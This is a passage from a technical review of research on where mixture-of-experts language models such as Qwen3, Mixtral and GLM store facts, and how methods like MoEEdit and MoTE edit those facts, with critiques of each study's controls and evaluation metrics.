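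$$\Delta = \text{logit(Virginia)} - \text{logit(Milan)}.$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact prompt and save each expert layer's output at the last token, "in".
2. Add random noise to the initial embeddings of the subject, "Virginia State Route 33", and run the prompt again. $\Delta$ falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one layer's expert output at the last token with the saved one. The rise in $\Delta$ is the layer's effect.
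4. Repeat the noisy run once more and restore only one expert's contribution to that layer.

For the last step, let $c_e$ be the output of expert $e$ multiplied by its routing weight, or zero if the router did not select it. Lu and colleagues added the vector

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{intact}) - c_e(\text{noisy})$$

to the layer's output in the noisy run. They held routing fixed, which means that they measured each contribution under the selection and weights that the router had produced in that run. They did not let another expert take the place of the one under study or rescale the remaining weights.

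They used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. Every fact had a right answer and an alternative, each a single token. The intact model had to score the right answer at least one logit above the alternative, and the noise had to reduce that gap by at least half a logit. They considered only experts that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts, so that an expert could not be chosen for doing well on just one or two.

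### Expert 69 in layer 44

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring the whole layer (logits) | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Effect of restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's lead over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |
| Test facts on which the chosen expert ran | 116 of 128 | 83 of 128 |

In the version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had not yet trained as a chatbot, expert 69 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. It ranked first in all 25 combinations of five random splits and five thresholds for how often an expert had to run, and also when Lu and colleagues left whole types of relation out of the selection.

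Part of expert 69's lead comes from the size of its output. It led the active expert with the closest routing weight by 0.459 logits, and by 0.188 after Lu and colleagues scaled both contributions to the same length. Size therefore accounts for more than half of the lead, so their conclusion that routing weight and size do not explain the advantage holds only for the remainder.

The expert's contribution also depends on the fact. When Lu and colleagues inserted the contribution that expert 69 had made to a different fact, the average effect was −0.032. This rules out a general boost to correct answers, but it doesn't show that the expert singles out Virginia. A contribution taken from another fact will often concern a different kind of relation, and an expert that merely favoured American places would also help "Virginia" against "Milan" and be useless for a question about a musician's genre.

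Restoring expert 69 has about half the effect of restoring layer 44, but both effects are small. The noise lowered $\Delta$ by 5.7 logits on average. Restoring the layer recovered about 16% of that loss, and restoring the expert recovered about 8%. The expert's share stayed near 8% when Lu and colleagues made the noise weaker or stronger. Restoring the expert made the right token more probable in 67% of the test facts but did not return it to first place in any of them.

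Holding routing fixed probably matters little for this result. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts at the last token of multiple-choice questions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma 4, then repeated the replacements while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. With the later experts fixed, the average effect on the answer was 91% as large in Qwen3.6 and 93% as large in Gemma. Most of an expert's influence at that position therefore doesn't come from changing which experts run later, though such a change can still matter for a particular question. Also, only three layers follow layer 44, so there are few later layers in which routing could change.

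### A pair in Mixtral

No single expert stood out in Mixtral. Expert 6 in layer 19, the one chosen, restored less than the other expert that ran beside it. In a larger sample with looser entry rules, it restored 0.124 logits less, but the margin of error included zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that expert 6 is unremarkable than that it is worse than its peers.

Restoring both selected experts together raised $\Delta$ by 0.461, almost exactly as much as restoring the whole layer. This was nearly inevitable, because Mixtral runs only two experts per layer and has no shared ones. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the pair with other pairs, and found that it raised $\Delta$ by 0.303 more than randomly chosen pairs did. This is also a weak test, because an expert that ran in neither the intact nor the noisy run has no output to restore.

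A harder comparison used the 70 test facts on which the noise had changed the layer's routed set. It compared the original pair with other pairs drawn from the experts active in either run, and the original pair still did better by 0.176 on average. So the router's selection for the intact prompt matters as a set. But the experts' contributions simply add up in this test, so it provides no evidence that the two experts do anything together that they could not do separately.

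The contrast between the models is surprising, because one would expect a fact to be more diluted in Qwen3, which uses eight experts per token, than in Mixtral, which uses two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 smaller experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones. But the models also differ in their training data, their tokens and the facts that passed the filters, so comparing them cannot show whether narrower roles explain the contrast.

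### Can an expert that runs on every fact store one of them?

Expert 69 in layer 44 ran on 116 of the 128 test prompts, whereas an average expert in that layer would run on 8. It therefore cannot be reserved for Virginia State Route 33, but it could store many facts or perform a step used in recalling many facts.

| Relation | Test facts | Effect of restoring expert 69 (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | 1.39 |
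| Administrative region | 6 | 1.24 |
| Country | 6 | 1.07 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 1.01 |
| Citizenship | 9 | 0.83 |
| Native language | 12 | 0.43 |
| Playing position in sport | 6 | 0.04 |
| Genre | 7 | 0.02 |

Expert 69 helps when the answer is a place and hardly at all when it is a genre or a playing position. This pattern is clear enough, though the groups are tiny. It fits what Herbst and colleagues found in the same layer of Qwen3, where several experts had labels for different kinds of place names.

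The selection rule made such a result likely. An expert that ran only on questions about roads in Virginia could not have reached the threshold of 64 facts, however important it was for answering those questions. Lu and colleagues had a good statistical reason for the threshold, but it meant that their experiment could find only generalists. Their failure to find an expert dedicated to one fact is therefore not evidence that no such expert exists.

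The generalist pattern also appears in work that does not use this threshold. Li and colleagues ranked expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE among the top five experts for capitals, languages and birthplaces.

A generalist expert could still hold separate facts in separate neurons. Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons in six models by the average size of each one's contribution to the layer's output, including the routing weight, and compared the top 6.25% across samples of text. Two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the two samples had used the same experts but random neurons inside them. Particular neurons therefore serve particular domains, even in experts that serve several. Zhou and colleagues did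 not test whether the same is true of facts. If it is, Virginia and Seattle could depend on different neurons in expert 69, and the expert would be too large a unit to locate either fact.

Another possibility is that expert 69 only strengthens an answer that earlier layers have retrieved, as the place-name experts in the same layer may do. Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so they could not have detected retrieval at the subject's last token, where Meng and colleagues place it. With "Virginia State Route 33", a model could even copy the answer, "Virginia", from the subject.

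Even in a dense model, the apparent location of a fact depends on how researchers measure it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL and compared the effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the input with noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones on the answer's probability, but only 0.77 times their effect on the logit difference. When they replaced the subject with another one instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. Lu and colleagues used noise and the logit difference, the combination that gave the last subject token the smallest effect relative to the middle ones. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results with noise can depend heavily on its strength, but Lu and colleagues did confirm that expert 69's effect stayed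 positive at four noise levels.

### Questions that a model answers in only some languages

Bandarkar and colleagues used naturally occurring errors instead of artificial corruption. Language models often answer a factual question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. If a model stores facts independently of language, the wrong answers may arise because the question takes a different route through the experts. Comparing the routes for right and wrong answers could then reveal which experts the fact depends on.

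They used 783 questions, such as which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). Each question came in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset. They tested the chatbot version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air. GLM has 106 billion parameters and 45 layers, each of which selects 8 of 128 experts and also has a shared expert. GLM gave mixed results across languages on 482 questions, and Qwen3 did on 419. The models got nearly all the rest wrong in every language, so there was no knowledge to locate.

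For every question and language, Bandarkar and colleagues averaged each expert's routing weight over all the tokens of the question and the answer. They then tried to remove experts that help with questions in general:

- They left out the first and last five or six expert layers, where routing depends strongly on the language.
- They excluded any expert that ranked in the top 1% by weight on more than 5% of a dataset's questions. This removed about one expert in twenty.
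- From each remaining weight they subtracted the expert's average for that language, so that an expert that is always busy in Thai would not look important for a particular fact.

The next step was a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the languages by an expert's weight and checks whether those with right answers tend to rank higher. Suppose a model answers correctly in three languages and wrongly in three others. If an expert has more weight in each of the first three than in any of the others, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 20, which just meets the usual 5% standard.

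That standard is too weak on its own. In Qwen3, the procedure tests more than 4,000 experts for each question, so about 200 could pass by chance. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore also required a minimum difference between the two groups' median weights, 0.005 for Qwen3 and 0.01 for GLM. These differences are substantial, since the average weight of an expert in these models is 1/128, or about 0.008. If more than 25 experts still qualified, the researchers kept the best 25.

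Finally, they simultaneously switched off all the experts identified for a question and asked the question again in every language. The router replaced each missing expert with the next-best one.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with identified experts | 381 | 325 |
| Experts switched off per question (average) | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Right answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
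| Right answers lost with another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost with random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Questions lost in every language | 69 | 38 |

This is the best evidence so far that recall of a particular fact can depend on a small set of experts. With 0.3% of the experts switched off, the model lost between a third and a half of its right answers. Switching off the experts identified for other questions did little more damage than switching off random ones, so each question's set contains more than the experts the model needs for short factual questions in general.

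### How far the controls reach

The random experts are a weak control, because an average expert runs on only one token in sixteen and many of the random ones would have contributed little to the question anyway. The experts taken from another question are a better control, but they were chosen for their weight on that other question. The experiment lacks a set of experts that had just as much weight on the question being tested, but in languages where the model answered correctly and incorrectly alike. Without this control, some of the damage could come from switching off heavily used experts, whether or not they had anything to do with the fact. Excluding experts that are heavily used on many questions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

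Averaging over the answer as well as the question causes another problem, because right and wrong answers contain different words. Some of the identified experts may respond to "Homo" once the model has written it and help it continue with "habilis". The model would need these experts to write the answer even if they hadn't helped choose it.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tested the experts on the same questions and in the same languages that they had used to identify them. Identifying the experts in some languages and testing them in the rest would have shown more directly whether a fact depends on the same experts when its wording changes.

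Languages may have been sorted into right and wrong partly by chance. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that models do worse in some languages largely because their answers there vary more from one attempt to the next. Combining several attempts improved the transfer of knowledge between languages by up to 12 points. If so, a wrong answer in Bengali does not always mean that the model failed to reach the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues found the same extra variation in languages with less training data. Mislabelled languages would mostly blur the contrast and hide relevant experts, so they are more likely to have weakened the team's results than produced them.

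They also tried the method on one dataset with 11 English wordings of each question instead of translations into 31 languages. With English wordings, the method identified experts for far fewer questions. Switching those experts off made GLM lose 34.5% of its right answers and Qwen3 lose 18.2%, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% with translations. The smaller number of wordings gave the statistical test less power. But the method did find some experts whose weights differed between English wordings of the same question, which is some evidence against the idea that a fact depends on the same experts however the question is worded.

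### Which facts resist

With the experts identified by the method switched off, GLM could still answer 312 of the 381 questions correctly in at least one language, and only the other 69 were lost in every language. Switching off the identified experts was markedly less effective for questions that a model had originally answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the model can reach such facts by several routes.

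The method also needs wrong answers for comparison, which excludes the facts that a model knows best. If a model can name the Space Needle's city in every language, it gives no wrong answers to compare. The results therefore apply to obscure facts that the model knows unreliably. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that these facts are the most likely to depend on a few components, so the figures of 48.0% and 35.5% probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary knowledge.

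The same figures may understate the experts' role in one respect. A few wrong answers became right when experts were turned off, slightly more than the 1% to 2% of answers that change between identical runs. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that when one route to an answer is blocked, the model sometimes reaches it by another. This rerouting could also preserve answers that were already right, making the blocked experts wrongly appear irrelevant.

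The identified experts are spread over the layers of both models. They are somewhat more common in three groups of layers in Qwen3 and slightly more common in layers 26 to 40 in GLM. Searching for a fact in a single layer, as Lu and colleagues did in layer 44, will miss most of such a set. The two studies could not have found the same experts in any case, because Bandarkar and colleagues left out the final layers of Qwen3, including layer 44.

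Even with only 381 questions, GLM's experts are shared between questions. The lists contain about 7,800 entries, drawn from at most 4,480 eligible experts, so an average expert appears on at least 1.7 lists. Bandarkar and colleagues report that most of the experts identified for a question are unique to it, but this can hardly be right across all the questions. The combination of experts seems to be particular to a fact, since another question's list does so little harm.

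Combinations of experts are also harder to analyse than single experts. Xu and colleagues measured the effects of replacing single experts, then added these effects to predict which pairs and triples would matter most. In Qwen3.6, the sums identified 69% of the five most influential combinations among 32 candidates. Ranking the 20 experts for a question by their separate effects could therefore misrepresent their joint effect.

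### Why boosting the same experts does not help

If the identified experts held the fact, making the model use them should improve its answers in the languages where it fails. Bandarkar and colleagues tried this briefly by raising the router's scores for those experts in all languages, and found no benefit. They conclude that the experts are necessary but not sufficient, because an expert can only work with the hidden state it receives. Running the right expert will not help if earlier layers have not recognised the subject of a question in Bengali.

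Expert 69 could improve the damaged prediction because Lu and colleagues inserted the output it had produced in the intact run, instead of having it compute a new one from the damaged input.

Forcing the router to use a particular expert can help when the rest of the model works normally. Li and colleagues suppressed one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE, which lowered its score on factual questions by 29%. Forcing the router to use expert 59 in layer 20 "recovered 85% of the original MRR", the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer. If this means that the score rose from 71% to 85% of its original value, the forced expert repaired about half of the damage. The model could already answer these questions before the head was suppressed, and nothing else was changed. This result is therefore compatible with the failure that Bandarkar and colleagues saw in languages where more may have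 gone wrong.

In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models often give wrong answers because the router gives low scores to experts that hold rare facts. They ablated experts on words that a model predicted poorly and measured how much its loss rose. They then raised the router's scores for the experts with the largest effects and moved part of the computation to layers that seemed to matter more for these words. Factual accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points across six measures and three models.

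The evidence that experts hold unused facts is weaker than that average suggests. On TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall among the six, the score rose by 1.2 points for Qwen3 and 3.7 for gpt-oss-20b but fell by 0.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The largest gains came from DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. The boost for a given expert is also the same for every question, so it cannot select the expert that holds a particular fact.

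The router sometimes passes over a better set of experts. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to graduate-level science questions. They then tried 32 random alternatives to the routed set in the model's last layer, each drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. On the most uncertain tokens, the model's own selection gave the next token of the solution an average probability of 50%, and the best alternative gave it 71%. This gap exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers picked the best of 32 alternatives already knowing the right token. But the model's own selection was the best of the 33 on only 1.6% of these tokens, about half as often as a random choice would be. So when a model is uncertain, the fact that the router left an expert out is weak evidence that the expert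 has nothing to contribute.

### Retrieval and storage

Neither group claims that the experts it found store facts. Lu and colleagues write that their measurements do not identify where knowledge is stored, and Bandarkar and colleagues write that an expert may only support some step in retrieving knowledge.

Ablation cannot distinguish an expert that stores the fact from one that performs another step needed to recall it. Removing an expert changes the routing in later layers and might also stop the model from recognising that "Space" and "Needle" together name a landmark. Conversely, an expert could store the fact and still be unnecessary because another expert stores it too.

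Neither study compared the expert's input with its output, which would be needed to show that the expert stores the fact. If it does, the hidden state entering the expert should identify the Space Needle without yet favouring Seattle, and the expert's output should favour Seattle.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Lu and colleagues adapted, did not indicate which layer of a dense model to edit. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information carried in another. If so, changing an answer by editing an expert's weights would not prove that the fact had been stored in that expert.

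## Rewriting a fact inside the experts

Premise 5 is that changing a fact's experts changes that fact and little else. Researchers can test this without knowing where a model stores the fact, because editing requires only a place to make the change, a target for it and a way to keep other outputs the same. The editing methods for mixture-of-experts models adapt earlier methods for dense models.

### Editing a dense model

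ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all treat the second matrix of a feed-forward block as a memory. This matrix, $W$, turns a key $k$, the pattern of neuron activity, into a value $Wk$, the block's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor takes three steps:

1. Choose a layer, usually by causal tracing.
2. Freeze the weights and search for an output $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it.
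3. Change $W$ so that the Space Needle's key yields $v^*$ while other keys yield what they did before.

The third step is a least-squares problem. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the facts to edit, $V_1$ their target outputs, and $K_0$ the keys from text that the edit should not affect. The editor looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2.$$

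The first term penalises missing the targets, the second penalises disturbing other outputs, and the third keeps the change small. A formula gives the minimum directly, so this step needs no further training.

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 alongside causal tracing, edits one fact in one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit addresses the damage that builds up over successive edits. It allows only weight changes $\Delta$ that lie in the null space of the preserved keys, so $\Delta k = 0$ for every preserved key $k$.

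Suppose each key has two numbers, the fact's key is (0.6, 0.8), and the editor must raise one number in the output for that key by 1. The smallest change to the matching row of $W$ is to add (0.6, 0.8), but this also raises the output for a second key, (1, 0), by 0.6. To protect the second key, the editor must leave the row's first entry unchanged and add 1.25 to the second, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Protection makes the change larger, and it would make the edit impossible if the fact's own key were (1, 0). In a real model, the preserved keys vary at least slightly in every direction, so the editor treats directions with variation below a chosen threshold as available for edits.

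### Sharing an edit among experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert has its own second matrix $W_n$ and computes its own key. Gu and colleagues extend the objective to

$$\sum_{i \in \text{edits}} \Big\| \sum_n g_{i,n}(W_n + \Delta_n)k_{i,n} - v_i \Big\|^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{preserved}} \Big\| \sum_n g_{j,n}\Delta_n k_{j,n} \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n \|\Delta_n\|^2,$$

where $g_{i,n}$ is the routing weight of expert $n$ on prompt $i$. The target $v_i$ applies to the weighted sum, so how far one expert has to change depends on what the others contribute.

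Suppose two experts, A and B, have routing weights 0.6 and 0.4, and each has a key of length one that stays the same for every wording. An edit must move the layer's output by 1 in some direction. If the editor changes only A, A's output must move by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The smallest joint change moves A's output by 1.15 and B's by 0.77, which gives the same total (0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 0.77 ≈ 1). The edit's effect on another prompt depends on that prompt's routing.

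| Routing weights on the new prompt | Edit in A alone | Edit shared by A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A 0.3, B not selected | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B 0.3, A not selected | 0 | 0.23 |
| Neither selected | 0 | 0 |

A paraphrase can therefore receive half of the edit, a third of it or none, even if the edit works perfectly on the original prompt. Splitting the change among several experts can preserve part of the edit when the router doesn't select A, but it weakens the edit when A is the only one of them selected. A dense model avoids this problem because its single matrix acts on every wording. The redundancy among experts that makes ablation so harmless also makes editing harder, because the experts that take over on a paraphrase may still promote "Seattle".

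Solving the objective for all the experts at once is impractical because, with 128 experts and keys of 1,000 numbers, the editor would have to invert a matrix with 128,000 rows. MoEEdit, which Gu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, instead updates one expert at a time, in random order, while holding the others fixed. Each update closes as much of the remaining gap as the penalty on large changes allows. The method goes through the experts four times for Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten times for gpt-oss-20b.

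The order in which the solver updates the experts can affect where the edit ends up. In the example, if the penalty is very small and the solver updates A first, A receives almost the full 1.67 and B barely changes. Later passes move only slowly towards the shared solution. A large change in an expert is then weak evidence that it had a special connection with the fact.

### Routing shift

An edit also alters the residual stream, from which later routers compute their scores. If it changes a later router's input by $\delta u$, the score of each expert $n$ in that layer changes by

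$$\delta s_n = e_n \cdot \delta u.$$

In the toy layer from the routing explanation, the input (2, 1) selected experts 3 and 1. If an edit in a previous layer moves that input to (1.4, 1.6), expert 1's score falls from 2 to 1.4 and expert 2's rises from 1 to 1.6, so expert 2 replaces expert 1. Expert 2 adds a different output to the stream, which can change which experts the next layer selects.

MoEEdit's remedy is a separate null-space projection for each expert. Gu and colleagues ran 100,000 samples through the model, recorded each expert's keys and found the directions in which those keys hardly varied. They call the matrix that keeps only those directions $P_n$ and write every change as

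$$\Delta_n = \hat{\Delta}_n P_n.$$

The solver chooses $\hat{\Delta}_n$ freely. On preserved text, $P_n$ reduces the key to nearly zero, so the expert's output barely changes and later routers receive nearly the same input. Keeping the output nearly fixed is stricter than stable routing requires, because only the part of $\delta u$ that lies along the expert embeddings can change which experts are selected. The projection is essentially AlphaEdit's, applied to each expert separately, and it protects preserved text against every kind of side effect. It gives no such guarantee for the edited prompts, where the layer's output has to change.

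Gu and colleagues measured the shift by dividing the number of experts in both the old and new routed sets by the number in at least one of them. If one of eight experts changes, the overlap is 7/9, or 78%. They edited 1,000 facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, confined each method's edits to layer 7 or below, and measured overlap in layers 11 to 40. Overlap was 87% to 90% with MoEEdit, equivalent to replacing about half an expert out of eight. With plain fine-tuning it was 24% to 31%, equivalent to replacing between four and five. The figures were almost the same for edited and unedited facts.

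The projection explains only part of this difference. Without it, MoEEdit's overlap fell to about 73%, still far above fine-tuning's. The rest must come from other features of the method, such as its small, targeted changes. The comparison also does not show that routing shift causes bad edits, since fine-tuning that damages a model in other ways would also disrupt its routing.

### Scores after a thousand edits

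Gu and colleagues edited the 1,000 facts in consecutive batches of 50 and tested the model after the last batch. These are the results on CounterFact.

| Model | State | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
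| | Plain fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

The unedited rows are the baseline for the others. Qwen3 gets about 15% of these comparisons wrong before any edit, so MoEEdit's specificity of 81.0 is a loss of only 3.5 points. That comes close to what premise 5 requires, at least by this measure. CounterFact's specificity test uses prompts about similar subjects, such as other software products when the edit concerns Bing Videos, so it would detect an edit that moved every product to a new owner.

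On gpt-oss-20b, the edit works on the original prompt but fails on more than half of the paraphrases. The worked example suggests one explanation. This model selects 4 of 32 experts per token, so each contributes more than one of Qwen3's eight, and more of the edit is lost when a paraphrase isn't routed to one of them. Measuring how much the experts selected for a prompt and its paraphrase overlap in the edited layers would settle the matter, but neither Gu and colleagues nor the later study that repeated the test reports this.

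The number of edited layers also differed (five in Qwen3, one in gpt-oss-20b), but that is probably not the reason, because a later run of MoEEdit on three layers of gpt-oss-20b reached only 38.8. The paraphrases are more likely to be part of the explanation. CounterFact puts unrelated text before them, which changes the hidden states and perhaps the routing. In ZsRE, another collection of facts, the paraphrases are plain rewordings, and MoEEdit's generalisation on gpt-oss-20b was 68.4. But ZsRE also scores answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

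### A faster method

*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a second editor, MoTE, which replaces the expert-by-expert solver with a direct formula. A batch of 50 edits supplies only 50 key patterns, so an algebraic rule called the Woodbury identity lets MoTE invert a matrix with 50 rows instead of one with a row for every number in every expert's key. MoTE solves the problem once, at the last edited layer, and gives each earlier layer a reduced share of the change, with half for the layer just before, a third for the one before that, and so on.

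On its own, this shortcut generalised poorly, scoring 69.7 for generalisation on Qwen3-30B-A3B despite an efficacy of 94.8. Maksimov and colleagues blame the assumption that experts are unrelated. They stacked the experts' matrices into a three-dimensional block, used a Tucker decomposition to find a limited set of directions that the experts share, and restricted edits to those directions. Generalisation rose to 82.6, but specificity fell from 83.7 to 79.6.

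| Model | MoEEdit: efficacy / generalisation / specificity | MoTE: efficacy / generalisation / specificity | Seconds, MoEEdit → MoTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 97.0 / 82.6 / 79.6 | 477 → 77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.9 / 38.8 / 80.9 | 94.6 / 37.6 / 81.9 | 469 → 89 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.4 / 78.6 / 78.0 | 89.2 / 68.4 / 75.3 | 717 → 113 |

The times exclude the search for the target outputs, which both methods need, so the overall speedup is less than sixfold. The MoEEdit scores come from a new run by Maksimov and colleagues. Generalisation on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 86.5 in their run and 94.1 in the original, a gap far larger than the stated margins of error. They used a later release of the model, which may explain the gap.

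MoTE disturbs routing more than MoEEdit does. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets of experts selected before and after the edit overlapped by only 60% to 74%, yet the editing scores were nearly as good, so a moderate routing shift evidently doesn't prevent a successful edit. Protecting other keys matters much more. When Maksimov and colleagues removed the null-space projection that protects them from MoTE, all three scores were about 50 on every model, the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers.

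The two methods also differ in which experts they change. MoEEdit's objective leaves an expert unchanged if its routing weight is zero on every edited prompt. MoTE builds each change from directions that all the experts share, so it generally alters every expert in an edited layer, including those that never ran on the fact. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that means 640 experts in five layers. MoTE generalised less well than MoEEdit on all three models on CounterFact, although changing every expert might be expected to help with paraphrases that select other experts. MoTE still edits facts well without singling out any expert, so its success gives little support to the idea that a fact is stored in particular experts.

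### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

MoEEdit changes whichever experts the router selects in layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it does not search for a fact's experts either. Lu and colleagues picked layer 44 when they traced facts in the base version of the same model. The two results may be compatible, because editors in the ROME family usually write at the last token of the subject's name. An early layer could retrieve the fact at that token, which Lu and colleagues did not examine. But the edits would also succeed if layers 3 to 7 had never held the fact and were only a good place to override it.

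Studies of dense models suggest treating where a fact is located and where it can be edited as separate questions. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, traced each one, and then edited it with ROME in nine different layers. If editing works best where the fact is, facts with a strong tracing effect in a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so these facts were slightly harder to change. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

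Those percentages make the case look a little stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves tracing little to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

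The best layer to edit may depend more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact in every layer of three dense models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the single layer reached an efficacy of 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, against 100% for the best layer per fact, and it did at least as well in the other two models. The gap was widest on WikiBio, a collection of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL. The layer identified by causal tracing scored only 68.9% on the same test. If each fact had to be edited in the layer where it is stored, using one layer for all facts should have reduced efficacy far more.

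Tracing sometimes identifies the right layers to edit, on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, but the relationship depended on the model. Even a perfect match between layer averages would not show whether different facts need to be edited at different layers.

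Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that tracing effects on the final output is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that edits placed this way often did no better than updating the whole model. But they argue that such tracing mostly finds the parts that extract a fact and format the answer, so they looked instead for the layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For athletes and their sports, these were the feed-forward layers where a simple classifier could suddenly identify the sport from the hidden state.

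Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only those layers in three dense models. These edits held up better than edits to layers chosen by tracing when the question became multiple choice, and the old answers were harder to restore by retraining on half of the edited facts. On this evidence, location matters little for making the model give a new answer, but it does matter for changing what the model represents about the subject. Hase and colleagues' main measure was ROME's success score, which reflects only whether the model gives the new answer.

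Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. A common method makes a model more truthful by adjusting 16 attention heads that seem to encode truthfulness, and adjusting random heads the same way helps much less. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment at each location, 16 random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and adjusting any one of five of them worked as well as fine-tuning the model for truthfulness without restricting the change to chosen heads. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of location. Truthfulness is a general tendency, and a single fact may behave differently, but any claim to have located a fact by editing should be tested against the best edits at random locations.

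A control that edits a random expert would usually fail simply because the router does not select that expert, so the failure would not show where the fact is stored. A fairer test would edit the selected experts in many different layers. The fine-tuning baselines happen to come close to this. For the CounterFact results, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and layer 0 of gpt-oss-20b, and in both models the new answer became more likely than the old one for more than 80% of facts. These are poor edits because they badly reduced specificity, but they show that editing at very different depths can force a new answer.

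### Can the model use the new fact?

The scores for mixture-of-experts models come from lenient tests. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. An edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" would pass if the model then gave "Paris" a probability of 2%, "Seattle" 1% and an irrelevant word 60%, although the model would never output "Paris" if it always chose the most probable word.

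Many editing benchmarks also use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as appending the correct answer to the question and having the model predict all the answer's tokens in one pass. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model predicts "Coppola" after being given "Horacio", even if it would have started its own answer with a different word.

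Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these conventions matter. They edited three dense models to correct real mistakes, one fact at a time, then let the models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. This average understates the ROME family's results, since ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Two methods that store edits in added components lowered it, largely because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with incorrect text. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to about 10%.

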